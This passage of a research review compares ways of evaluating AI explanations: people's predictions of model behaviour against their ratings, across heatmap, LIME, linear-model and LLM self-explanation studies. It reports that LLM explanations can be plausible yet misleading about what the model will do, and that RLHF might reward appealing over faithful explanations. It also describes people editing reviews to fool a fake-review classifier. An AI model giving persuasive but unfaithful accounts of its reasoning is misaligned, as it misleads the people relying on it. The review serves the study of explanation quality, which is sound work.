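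It is also unclear why people rated LIME higher. LIME showed the ten most important words, while SHAP scored every word in the passage. Otherwise the two displays are much alike, with words coloured by how far they push the detector towards one label. The researchers suspect that length contributed to LIME's poor results. A short list might also be more pleasant to read, which would explain part of LIME's half-point lead in ratings regardless of which words it chose.

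### Heatmaps that are wrong by a known amount

When people predict a real model's behavior badly, researchers can't easily tell whether the explanations were wrong or the people failed to learn from them. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing both the AI and its explanations. They made each curve by generating a random wiggly line of 200 points and adding a peak or valley, 30 points wide and in a random place, that determined the curve's class. The wiggles were about as large as the peak or valley, so people could rarely find it without help.

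A heatmap marked the place, and the researchers shifted it sideways so that 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the highlighted stretch overlapped with the true one. Each of the 200 participants saw only one kind of heatmap. They guessed the AI's label for 20 training curves, learning the right answer after each, and then guessed the labels for 20 test curves without feedback. The heatmap stayed on screen throughout.

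| Correctness of heatmap | Participants | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70 and 55 per cent correctness than at 100. The comparison between 85 and 100 was inconclusive, because the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 15 points to a rise of nearly two. Accuracy did not differ detectably between 70 and 55, probably because people at 70 per cent correctness were already close to guessing.

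With fully correct heatmaps, the average combines some people who predicted very well with others who stayed near 50 per cent accuracy, even though all of them could see exactly where to look. Less correct heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who did well. When the heatmaps were 70 or 55 per cent correct, nobody got more than 15 of the 20 curves right.

Some of the people who predicted best described the wrong rule, writing that the AI went by the trend of the curve, its variability or the position of the highlighting. Conversely, in the group with 85 per cent correctness, only eight of the 17 people who described the rule correctly predicted at least 16 curves correctly. When a heatmap is slightly off, a person can know that peaks matter and still look at the wrong one.

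Across all four groups, 23 people described only the heatmap, saying, for example, that the AI "focused on the hot areas". They apparently mistook the heatmap for the pattern, when it was only meant to show where the pattern was.

After the test, participants rated five statements from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Agreement fell to 40 per cent when the heatmaps were 70 per cent correct, and to 37 per cent when they were 55 per cent correct. A researcher comparing average ratings would therefore have preferred the correct heatmaps, but the ratings were less sensitive than the predictions. With about 50 people in each group, the difference in prediction accuracy between 100 and 70 per cent correctness is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = .0001), while the difference between 59 and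 40 per cent agreement is borderline significant by a simple test.

Ratings were much less informative about individuals. Averaged over the four groups, they hardly correlated with prediction accuracy. The correlations were between 0.28 and 0.43 in the group with fully correct heatmaps, but most were close to zero in the other groups.

Baer and colleagues then split the group with fully correct heatmaps by whether people had predicted at least 16 curves correctly. Ratings still correlated weakly with accuracy among the good predictors (0.21 to 0.33), but not among the rest (−0.15 to 0.10). If this holds up, people who have failed to learn how a model behaves can't tell from their own sense of understanding how badly they have failed. But the two subgroups contained only 23 and 28 people, and the researchers warn against making much of the comparison.

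### Forgetting

When Chan and colleagues found that ratings and guesses agreed closely, people had rated and made guesses about the same highlighted sentence. In the forward tests by Hase and Bansal and by Schoenegger and colleagues, people rated the explanation of one text and predicted the label of another, so they also had to remember what they had learned.

Some participants told Hase and Bansal that they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the 16 examples. Colin and colleagues designed a test to reduce this problem. Participants studied five images at a time, each shown with the classifier's label and a heatmap of the regions that had influenced that label. They then predicted the labels of seven new images without heatmaps, with the five examples still available on the same page. The researchers recruited 1,150 people and assigned each to one condition.

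One classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background (snow or grass) instead of the animal. Averaged over three rounds, people who had seen no heatmaps predicted its labels correctly about 62 per cent of the time, compared with about 82 per cent for people who had seen heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights broad regions of an image. This gain is far larger than any in the study by Hase and Bansal, so memory may well have held their participants back.

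This can't fully explain the results, however. With a classifier that told red foxes from kit foxes, none of the six heatmap methods improved predictions, even though the examples were just as easy to consult. Colin and colleagues think this is because a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier but not what about those parts mattered. Knowing that snow matters is enough to predict the husky classifier, but knowing that the ears matter is not enough if both foxes have ears and the classifier uses some detail of their shape. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) report a similar result in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Heatmaps helped people learn about some of the features a network was sensitive to, but gave very limited help in predicting its output for new images.

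Colin and colleagues didn't collect ratings, so their study doesn't show whether ratings would agree better with predictions once people no longer had to rely on memory. The other studies suggest that forgetting isn't the main reason for the gap between ratings and predictions. Hase and Bansal looked for a link between ratings and correct predictions in the counterfactual test, where the explanation stayed on screen while people predicted. Baer and colleagues' participants could also see the heatmap, and had only one simple rule to remember. Finally, people who forget an explanation should predict about as well as they did before seeing it, but with LIME they predicted worse.

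### Luck, and scores that hardly differ

Two measures can't correlate strongly if most of the variation in one is luck. Random guessing on 20 two-choice questions gives an average score of 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 11.2 points. In the group with the least correct heatmaps, scores had a standard deviation of 12.5 points, so luck accounted for roughly four-fifths of the variance and there were few differences in skill for the ratings to reflect. With fully correct heatmaps, luck accounted for only about 15 per cent of the variance.

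This casts doubt on the idea that ratings become uninformative *because* the explanations are wrong. Suppose ratings depend on real skill in the same way in all four groups, and their correlation with accuracy is 0.35 when the heatmaps are fully correct. In the other three groups, skill varies less and luck explains more of the variation in accuracy, which would be enough to lower the correlation to about 0.22, 0.07 and 0.05. With about 50 people per group, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.14, so values near zero in all three would be unsurprising. Baer and colleagues point out that the group with 85 per cent correctness still included some people who predicted well, yet its correlations were near zero for most statements. Those correlations are lower than the expected 0.22, but not by enough to rule out chance.

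Ratings can also bunch together. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of heatmap in a study of 166 graduates in information technology (168 according to the paper's methods section), each of whom saw one kind. In each of 12 rounds, participants looked at three images of the same class with heatmaps, then estimated how often the classifier was right about that class and predicted which of six further images it would classify correctly.

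| Heatmap | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions on further images | Satisfaction (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% | 3.98 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% | 3.91 |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% | 3.87 |

Grad-CAM users estimated the classifier's accuracy significantly better than either other group, and made significantly fewer wrong predictions than LIME users. Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between any of the groups. Kares and colleagues conclude that performance measures and subjective ratings give different results about which heatmap is best.

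A milder reading seems just as good. The heatmaps rank in the same order on all three measures in the table, but the satisfaction scores are too close together to confirm that order. The differences in performance are also small, and there was no group without heatmaps, so it is unclear whether any of the three helped. The satisfaction scores clearly don't reflect how badly people did in absolute terms. Participants rated their satisfaction with the explanations at nearly 4 out of 5, but their estimates of the classifier's accuracy were off by about 20 points.

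### Explanations that persuade

In the study by Schoenegger and colleagues, people predicted the detectors worse after seeing LIME explanations that they liked. Persuasion would explain this, but forgetting and luck don't explain it well. If an explanation convinces people that irrelevant words matter, they will replace a rough but fairly good impression of the detector with a confident and mistaken one.

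Some independent evidence suggests that LIME's explanations were misleading in this case. The researchers spliced together sentences from human-written and machine-written passages and had the detectors label the result. A faithful method should then give its highest score to a word from the kind of passage the detector chose. SHAP did so 69.2 per cent of the time, LIME 54.6 per cent and random scores 56.5 per cent. LIME also often gave quite different explanations when run again on the same passage, which a person who sees only one run cannot notice.

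However, LIME was the only method that clearly helped people predict Hase and Bansal's income model, and it also had the highest ratings there. Its explanations may work better for a model with a handful of inputs than for a detector that responds to subtle patterns across a hundred words. If so, raters liked LIME both when its explanations were informative and when they weren't.

An earlier experiment with image classifiers, reported in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), supports the same conclusion. Fifty crowdworkers used heatmaps to judge which of two concepts had mattered more to a model. They were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They said they were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

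But there is little sign that the people who rated explanations most highly predicted worst, as they would tend to if persuasion were common. In the study by Baer and colleagues, higher ratings went with somewhat better predictions or with no difference. The intervals that Hase and Bansal report make a strong negative link unlikely. Across the nine pairings of method and detector in the study by Schoenegger and colleagues, the rank correlation between change in accuracy and agreement that the explanation would help is about −0.4, which could easily arise by chance with nine values. LIME's highest ratings did come with one of its two largest falls in accuracy, eight answers out of 72. However, the study reports averages for each group of four people, which don't show whether the participants who liked LIME most were the ones it misled.

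## Whether either measure predicts how people do at a real task

People usually want an explanation of a model's output to help them make a decision, such as a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy or a moderator deciding whether to delete a post. Simulation accuracy and subjective ratings are stand-ins for how useful an explanation is in such tasks. Researchers can check these measures by having people do the task itself.

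In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) argue that an explanation is valuable only to the extent that it improves decisions. They recommend first checking whether a task leaves any room for improvement. In their example, a doctor scores 1 for ordering a biopsy on a patient with the disease, 0 for ordering one on a healthy patient, and 0.5 for not ordering one. An ideal doctor who used all the information about each patient would score about 0.12 more than one who treated everyone alike, an improvement of roughly a quarter. No explanation could raise a doctor's score above that ideal, so if the gap were close to zero, even an excellent explanation would look useless.

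Explanations often make no difference. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions. About half of the studies provided explanations, and these did not significantly improve the decisions.

### Guessing the AI's answer and giving one's own

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, ran the same test twice, once as forward simulation and once as a real decision. Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food, and the question was always whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered it too, and got a quarter of the plates wrong.

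In the first experiment, 183 people saw the plate's true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the second, 102 people gave their own answer without seeing the fat content. Of these, 18 had no help, 19 saw the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with an explanation.

Everyone who got explanations saw two kinds, each for half of the plates. The kind the paper calls inductive showed four photographs of food that the AI had identified as similar, and the kind it calls deductive listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

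| | Similar photographs | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| **Giving one's own answer** | | |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred by | 37% | 63% |

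People who made real decisions preferred the ingredient lists, trusted them more and found them more helpful. But they caught the AI's mistakes much more often when they were shown the photographs. For example, one recommendation was wrong because the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which people could see by comparing the photographs.

The preferences also reversed between the two experiments. The people predicting the AI were asked which version they would rather use to judge the fat content themselves, and most chose the photographs. Most of the people who actually judged the fat content chose the ingredient lists. Yet the first group's preference better predicted which explanation exposed mistakes.

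Buçinca and colleagues conclude that results from proxy tasks may not carry over to real ones, but the evidence that this applies to simulation accuracy is weaker than their conclusion suggests. Simulation accuracy was the same for both explanations, and overall accuracy at the real task was nearly the same (about 74 per cent with the photographs and 73 with the lists, going by the figures in the table). The explanations did differ in how accurate people were at the real task when the AI was wrong, and simulation accuracy did not reflect this.

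The design may have made it miss this. Participants knew the true fat content, so they could give the true answer instead of predicting the AI's, without having to solve the task. When the explanation was wrong, they predicted the AI's answer only 40 or 41 per cent of the time. That is worse than guessing, as we would expect if many of them just gave the true answer.

Explanations did help with the real task. People were right 46 per cent of the time without the AI, 68 per cent with its recommendations, and 74 per cent with recommendations and explanations. They would have been right 75 per cent of the time if they had accepted every recommendation.

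Buçinca and colleagues think the preferences changed because predicting the AI forces people to study the explanations, whereas people making a decision can skip them. This has some support from a study in which eleven people did the real task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the photographs, like the people in the prediction experiment, perhaps because talking made them pay attention.

### Better predictions of the model, but no better decisions

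Unlike the food study, which gave the two tasks to different people, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) had the same people predict a model's output, say how much they trusted it, and then make a decision. In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. The model used either two or eight features, and its formula was either shown or hidden. All four versions made the same predictions for typical apartments.

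People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. They were also a quarter of a point more confident, on a five-point scale, that the model was right than people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula. Neither advantage led to noticeably better price estimates. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same results for predicting the model and estimating prices, but the difference in confidence was no longer significant.

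Seeing the formula made people worse at correcting one kind of error. Both models added $350,000 per bathroom, so they badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. In a later experiment, the gap almost disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, so the formula had probably distracted people from the number of bathrooms.

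A formula is a more complete explanation than any set of highlighted words. The participants learned from it how to predict the model's output, but they could not tell when that output was unreasonable.

### Editing a review to fool the classifier

Explanations can also help with a task without improving simulation. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) used classifiers that distinguish genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, a task people get right only about 60 per cent of the time. The 173 crowdworkers guessed the classifier's label for a review, then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the classifier's confidence or change its label. They could not change what the review said about the stay. The classifier's output updated as they typed.

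Each person worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with a test review after every two training reviews so they had less to remember. People saw explanations only during training, after they had guessed. The table shows the results for a classifier built on the language model BERT, with about 25 people in each group.

| Explanation during training | Labels guessed correctly | Test reviews whose label people changed | Average drop in confidence on test reviews |
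|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Highlights from a simpler model | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| The same highlights plus a word list | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

The simpler model was a linear one that Arora and colleagues had trained to imitate the BERT classifier. The list gave the 20 words most associated with each label in the linear model.

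None of the explanations significantly improved people's guesses. But people who saw the word list changed the label two and a half times as often as those who saw no explanation, a difference far too large to be due to chance. They also had the lowest simulation accuracy of the five groups, so a researcher who measured only simulation would have concluded that the list was useless.

This makes sense because the two tasks need different amounts of knowledge. A person predicting a label has to weigh all the clues in a review against one another, but can push the label towards the other class by remembering a few words that the classifier associates with that class and adding them. About 18 per cent of this group's insertions in the test contained a word from the list.

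For a second, purely linear classifier, the benefit of showing people its own word weights was much less certain. Confidence on test reviews fell about three points further with these explanations than without any. This difference is significant at the 5 per cent level according to the paper's text, but only at the 10 per cent level according to its table.

Fooling a detector is a real task mainly for spammers and people who test detectors for weaknesses. But it requires people to act on what they have learned, and it revealed differences between explanations that simulation did not reveal.

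### Written explanations that help people answer questions

In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested explanations that language models wrote in sentences. Five crowdworkers answered a question, read a model's explanation of its own answer, and answered again. An explanation was "useful" if the majority answer went from wrong to right, "not useful" if that answer was wrong at the end, and "unsure" if that answer was right both times.

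| | Useful | Not useful | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions that need several facts | 18% | 35% | 47% |
| Multiple-choice science questions | 15% | 55% | 30% |

The "not useful" column combines explanations that failed to correct a mistake with explanations that caused one, so these figures don't show whether people did better or worse overall. The share of useful explanations is low partly because people could already answer some of the questions.

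For the yes-or-no questions, Joshi and colleagues also had people judge eight properties of each explanation, including whether it was grammatical, was factually accurate, added new information, and supported the model's answer. No single property or pair was enough to identify the useful explanations. A combination of six was weakly associated with usefulness (a log-odds of 0.139, or about 15 per cent higher odds).

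Support for the model's answer, one of the two properties left out, is the closest of the eight to an alignment rating. Joshi and colleagues explain that when the model's answer is wrong, an explanation that supports it well will lead people to the wrong answer too.

A useful explanation also doesn't have to be true. One question was whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. The explanation said that the movement began in the late 1600s and that Capone was born in 1888. The first date is wrong by more than two centuries, but people who had answered incorrectly switched to the correct answer, "yes". The explanation counted as useful, so improved answers on one question are not a perfect measure either.

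Joshi and colleagues checked for this by asking people related questions: some reworded the original, some had the opposite answer, and some needed similar reasoning. Useful explanations generally helped people answer these too, while the "not useful" ones often made their answers worse.

### Ratings and performance in more recent work

Two papers from 2025 compare explanations that people can act on with "placebic" ones, which look like explanations but tell people nothing useful. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, actionable explanations significantly improved performance, but survey answers did not differ significantly between actionable explanations, placebic ones and no explanation. *Beyond Satisfaction* reports that people were more satisfied with explanations after performing well, regardless of the explanations' quality. This finding makes it more likely that the weak correlation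 Silva and colleagues found between ratings and performance arose because participants already knew their scores.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people used explanations of an AI agent's behaviour to work out which of four goals it was pursuing. The explanation method that led to the most correct answers (53 per cent) also got the highest ratings. The method with the second-best accuracy (34.9 per cent) got the lowest ratings in every category, but it was not significantly better than guessing (25 per cent), so the low ratings were reasonable. Across individual answers, most ratings did not correlate with accuracy.

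### Is predicting the model a minimal requirement?

Baer and colleagues accept that success at forward simulation doesn't necessarily lead to good decisions, but they defend the test on the grounds that "the ability to predict the AI's decisions is a minimal requirement". If an explanation can't help people predict the AI in a controlled setting, where they have no knowledge of their own to fall back on, it is unlikely to improve their decisions in practice.

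The apartment study clearly supports the part about passing. It also gives some support to the part about failing, because people who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst at predicting the model and also made the worst price estimates. But the hotel reviews count against it. People know little about spotting fake reviews, so the setting is close to the one Baer and colleagues have in mind, and the word list helped people manipulate the classifier without helping them predict it. (The 95 per cent interval for the list's effect on simulation runs from −6.9 to 3.6 points, so a large hidden gain is unlikely.)

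Forward simulation also requires people to predict an output that someone making a decision with an AI's help can usually see. That person needs to know whether to accept the output. The highlighted word "Posting" would have failed a simple forward simulation test because it didn't reveal the newsgroup classifier's label, but it was a good reason to distrust the classifier.

People need outside knowledge to spot that kind of fault, as Chen and colleagues' second theorem implies. A test that removes this knowledge is good for measuring what people learned about the model, but it also removes the main way explanations help with decisions.

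Being able to predict a model's behavior seems to be a minimum requirement for some uses and not for others. Someone who has to decide in advance which cases to hand over to a model needs to anticipate what it will do. For that use, a failed simulation test counts against the explanation, provided the test was large enough to detect a success. With margins of error of around ten points, as in Hase and Bansal's study, an explanation could be quite useful and still show no significant gain.

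### Do people ignore explanations they dislike?

One argument for ratings is that an explanation can't help anyone who won't read it. Buçinca and colleagues concede that trust and preference may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an AI's explanations and follow its recommendations.

Their results fit the part about following recommendations. People followed the AI's wrong answers 52 per cent of the time with the ingredient lists, which they preferred, and 37 per cent of the time with the photographs. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers with the lists. If anything, people seem to have paid less attention to the explanations they liked. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations also made people rely on an AI more, largely when it was wrong, and their overall accuracy barely changed.

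Following an explanation closely doesn't guarantee a benefit. Arora and colleagues recorded which words people edited. Among people working with the BERT classifier, those who saw LIME highlights followed them most closely. They made 67 per cent of their first substitutions on the most highlighted fifth of the words, compared with 51 per cent for people who saw integrated gradients and 47 per cent for those who saw the simpler model's highlights. But the LIME group then changed the fewest labels in the test.

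The benefit of an explanation depends on how many people use it and how much it helps those who do. Suppose 30 per cent of people read a dull explanation that raises their accuracy by ten points, while 90 per cent read an attractive one that lowers theirs by five. Averaged over everyone, accuracy rises by three points with the dull explanation and falls by four and a half with the attractive one. Ratings might help to estimate how many people will read each explanation, but they are of little use for estimating how it will change readers' accuracy.

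Whether subjective ratings predict how often people choose to open an explanation is largely untested, because the food, apartment and hotel-review experiments always showed the explanation. A direct test would hide it behind a button and compare people's earlier ratings with how often they opened it.

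## Predicting and rating explanations written by language models

When language models explain their answers in sentences, the explanations usually contain the answer. In two of the studies described here, researchers told the models to end every explanation with "So the answer is" followed by yes or no. Asking people to predict that answer would only test whether they had read the last sentence. Removing that sentence wouldn't help much, because the rest of the explanation would usually still reveal the answer.

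Researchers therefore show people a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and ask them to predict how the model would answer a related question. This is counterfactual simulation, as in Hase and Bansal's second test, but with a new question instead of an edited review.

Written explanations also give raters more to like than highlighted words do. A rater can check whether the claims are true, whether they support the conclusion and whether they read well. A language model can write an explanation that meets all three criteria even if the reasons it gives had little influence on its answer.

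### Pork in Casablanca

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024; not the Chen team that imagined the alien) give an example in which someone asks OpenAI's GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. GPT-4 answers yes, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that people don't commonly eat pork in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country. A reader would expect GPT-4 to agree that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked, it answers no. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it gave the reader the wrong idea of what GPT-4 would do.

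Chen and colleagues score explanations on two measures:

simulation precision = share of follow-up questions on which the person's inference matches the model's answer

simulation generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of follow-up questions

Both measures count only the follow-ups whose answers people can infer from the explanation. Suppose there are three follow-ups, about pork belly, pepperoni pizza and cafés. People can't infer an answer about cafés from the explanation, so that question isn't counted. If GPT-4 answers "no" about pork belly and "yes, it is difficult" about pepperoni pizza, precision is one half.

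One similarity measure used for generality divides the number of words two questions share by the number of distinct words in the two combined, ignoring common words such as "is" and "to". "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it difficult to find a pepperoni pizza in Casablanca?" share two words out of eight, so their similarity is 0.25 and generality is 0.75. A broader explanation, such as "humans do not consume meat", would apply to more varied questions and score higher.

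### How people judged the follow-ups

The starter questions came from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts to answer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the follow-ups, ten for each explanation. Three crowdworkers judged each follow-up, and all the judges had passed a qualifying test with at least nine of 11 correct answers.

Chen and colleagues asked people whether the model's answer and explanation logically implied an answer to the follow-up question. People could fill gaps with common knowledge but had to follow the model's reasoning wherever it applied, even if it was absurd. For example, if a model has explained that omnivores can use chopsticks, it should answer "yes" when asked whether pigs can. If it has explained only that omnivores can eat meat, the explanation doesn't imply an answer about pigs and chopsticks, so the question was excluded.

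It is often hard to tell whether an explanation is enough to infer a model's answer to another question. One model's explanation was that a monkey wouldn't outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some people thought this was enough to infer the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since the model would presumably compare lifespans again. Others thought it wasn't, since the explanation doesn't give the lifespan of turtles or sharks. Agreement between pairs of judges was moderate, with a kappa of 0.50.

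Only about 59 per cent of the follow-up questions remained after this step. Hase and Bansal didn't let their participants skip items, because skipping can make an explanation look better than it is. Generality doesn't solve this problem, because it measures how varied the remaining questions are, not how many were removed.

### Is 80 per cent precision low?

For GPT-4, precision was 81.1 per cent when the model wrote its reasoning before answering (a chain-of-thought explanation) and 83.9 per cent when it justified its answer afterwards (a post-hoc explanation). For GPT-3.5, both figures were about 77 per cent. Chen and colleagues call these figures low, given that guessing would get half of the yes-or-no questions right. They also had people explain their own answers and then answer follow-up questions. The human explanations had a precision of 91.5 per cent, compared with 82.8 per cent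 for GPT-4's on the same questions.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) criticises the lack of a figure for how well people would have predicted the models' answers without the explanations. This omission matters a lot here, because the models answered about 76 per cent of the starter questions correctly. If they did equally well on the follow-ups, someone who knew all the true answers and ignored the explanations would match the models about 76 per cent of the time, only four points below the average precision of 80 per cent. Few people know all the answers, so the explanations may have helped more than this suggests.

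Mayne and colleagues also object that some follow-up questions mainly test knowledge of the world. In one case, a model's explanation puts the weight of a hummingbird at about two grams and a pea at about one, and the follow-up question is whether a pea could balance a dollar bill on a scale. To predict the model's answer, a person has to guess what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include.

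Chen and colleagues checked that their measure responds to bad explanations. They took questions that the model had answered correctly and forced it to justify the opposite answer. Precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent. The drop shows that people acted on what they read, but this test is easier than choosing between explanation methods, which usually requires comparing two explanations of the same answer.

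### Precision and plausibility

For each question, people also rated the plausibility of four explanations, one of each kind from each model. Chen and colleagues describe plausibility in the paper as factual correctness and logical coherence, but define it on their conference poster as "factuality and persuasiveness". They correlated the ratings with precision across the four explanations of each question, then averaged the correlations over questions. This design is sensible because an easy question can't create a correlation by raising both scores.

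Plausibility ratings were almost unrelated to whether explanations led to correct predictions, with an average correlation of 0.012, or 0.021 using ranks. Raters agreed somewhat about which explanations were plausible, as their scores correlated with one another at 0.388.

Chen and colleagues argue that noise in the plausibility ratings can't explain why the correlation is so weak. But the precision scores are noisy too, because each comes from only about six questions (ten follow-ups per explanation, 59 per cent of them usable). At a precision of 80 per cent, chance alone gives such a score a standard error of about 16 points, while the averages for the four kinds of explanation differ by only seven points. In a 2023 preprint, Chen and colleagues wrote that noise couldn't explain the result for either measure, but the published version makes this claim only about plausibility, which is easier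 to defend. Despite the noise in precision, a strong correlation would probably have shown up, but a modest one might not have.

Companies train language models partly on human approval, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If approval depends on plausibility, this training could make explanations more appealing without making the models easier to predict. Chen and colleagues raise this concern but didn't test it.

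### Explanations of summaries and medical advice

Readers cannot predict the exact wording of a summary, so Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, split each explanation into parts and check them separately. For example, if a model's explanation is that a summary should include the key event, a reader given a new article about the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics would expect the summary to mention the ceremony. Precision is the share of these expected items that appear in the model's new output.

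GPT-4 Turbo wrote the explanations, and three students per task checked them against new articles and new patients' questions.

| | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries, chain-of-thought | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries, post-hoc | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical suggestions, chain-of-thought | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical suggestions, post-hoc | 0.26 | 0.59 |

Limpijankit and colleagues conclude that the explanations help people predict summaries but leave a lot of room for improvement on medical advice. The figures for summaries are less impressive than they look. Almost any competent summary includes the key event, so a reader would expect it without an explanation, and again there was no condition without one. The researchers had also told the model to keep its explanations of summaries abstract, warning that it would be "HEAVILY penalized" for being too specific, and it is easy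 for a summary to match a vague explanation.

The students could also see the model's new output while checking it, so they weren't predicting anything. The study tests whether a model behaves as its explanation implies, which is closer to consistency than to how well a person can predict the model.

The medical figures may understate the quality of the explanations. Someone with chest pain during exercise might be advised to warm up properly. If the same person adds that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the advice should change, even though the first explanation was fine for the first question. GPT-4 Turbo also split the explanations, and it did so correctly for only 57 per cent of the medical ones, compared with 96 per cent of those for summaries.

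### More confident, but hardly more accurate

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, include the comparison that both of these studies lack. They recruited 28 volunteers, all students and most of them frequent users of language models, and used 50 StrategyQA questions, each with seven follow-ups. In the first phase, participants saw the starter question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up. In the second, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Each time, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5, guessed whether GPT-4 would answer the follow-up yes or no, and wrote a sentence or two about how they had decided. The researchers stressed that participants should predict GPT-4's answer even if they thought it was wrong.

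Mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent.

If a confidence of 1 meant a 50 per cent chance of being right and 5 meant certainty, with even steps between them, participants would have expected to get about 78 per cent right without explanations and 92 per cent with them. The scale didn't define its points this way, so these figures are rough, but participants were clearly much too confident.

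The table shows accuracy for each type of follow-up, with 100 questions per type. The examples illustrate the types and aren't necessarily questions from the test.

| Type of follow-up | Example | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added context | "Is this animal a good pet?" → "Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet?" | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced key word | "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" → "... a sports car?" | 76% | 80% |
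| Reversed assumption | "Did the king of France visit Berlin?" → the same question about a president, supposing that France had one instead of a king | 36% | 40% |
| Changed quantity | "Do all birds fly?" → "Do some birds fly?" | 82% | 84% |
| Written by GPT-4 | | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | | 56% | 54% |

None of these changes is large enough to rule out chance. With 100 answers in each cell, the margin of error on a change is at least ten points, and on the overall gain of two points it is about five. Hong and Roth describe the gain as measurable but report no significance test. (The language models that they also used as guessers gained much more.)

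The type of follow-up question affected people's accuracy much more than the explanations did. When a follow-up barely changed the question, people could repeat GPT-4's first answer and usually be right, which left little room for an explanation to improve their predictions. When the follow-up reversed an assumption, they were right less than half the time. The researchers had designed those questions to reverse the original answer, so people who expected GPT-4 to give the same answer again would often have been wrong.

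The participants' comments show how explanations can mislead. Some participants first guessed correctly, then switched to the wrong answer after reading the explanation because they relied on a convincing detail that didn't determine GPT-4's next answer. One participant wrote that the explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, "so police officers will be judged dangerous". Hong and Roth call such explanations persuasive but not diagnostic. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that GPT-4 applied again. For example, one explanation mentioned a programme that gives eligible pupils free or cheaper school lunches, and the follow-up was about guaranteed lunches.

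Participants rated how confident they were that they could "reason about what the robot will answer", not how good the explanations were. Their confidence jumped, but someone could find an explanation badly written and still feel sure what GPT-4 would answer. Some of the increase may also have come from practice, since nobody did a second round without explanations for comparison. The guidelines for the second phase encouraged people to quote the explanation in their comments, which may have led them to rely on it more.

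### Why the two studies look so different

People in Chen and colleagues' study correctly predicted GPT-4's answers more than 80 per cent of the time, while Hong and Roth's participants did so 47 per cent of the time on follow-ups that GPT-4 wrote, even with explanations. Both studies used questions from StrategyQA. Part of the gap arises because Chen and colleagues' judges could skip follow-ups. If they had guessed at random on the ones they skipped, they would have been right about 69 per cent of the time.

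Another likely reason is how the researchers obtained the follow-ups. Chen and colleagues showed the question-writing model the full explanation and asked for follow-ups whose answers a reader could guess from it. Hong and Roth's prompt seems to have included only the starter question and the yes-or-no answer, so many of their follow-ups may depend on things the explanation didn't cover. Real users will ask whatever they need to know, whether or not an earlier explanation covers it, so Chen and colleagues' precision probably overestimates how well such explanations help people predict the model's next answer.

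### Arguments for and against the same answer

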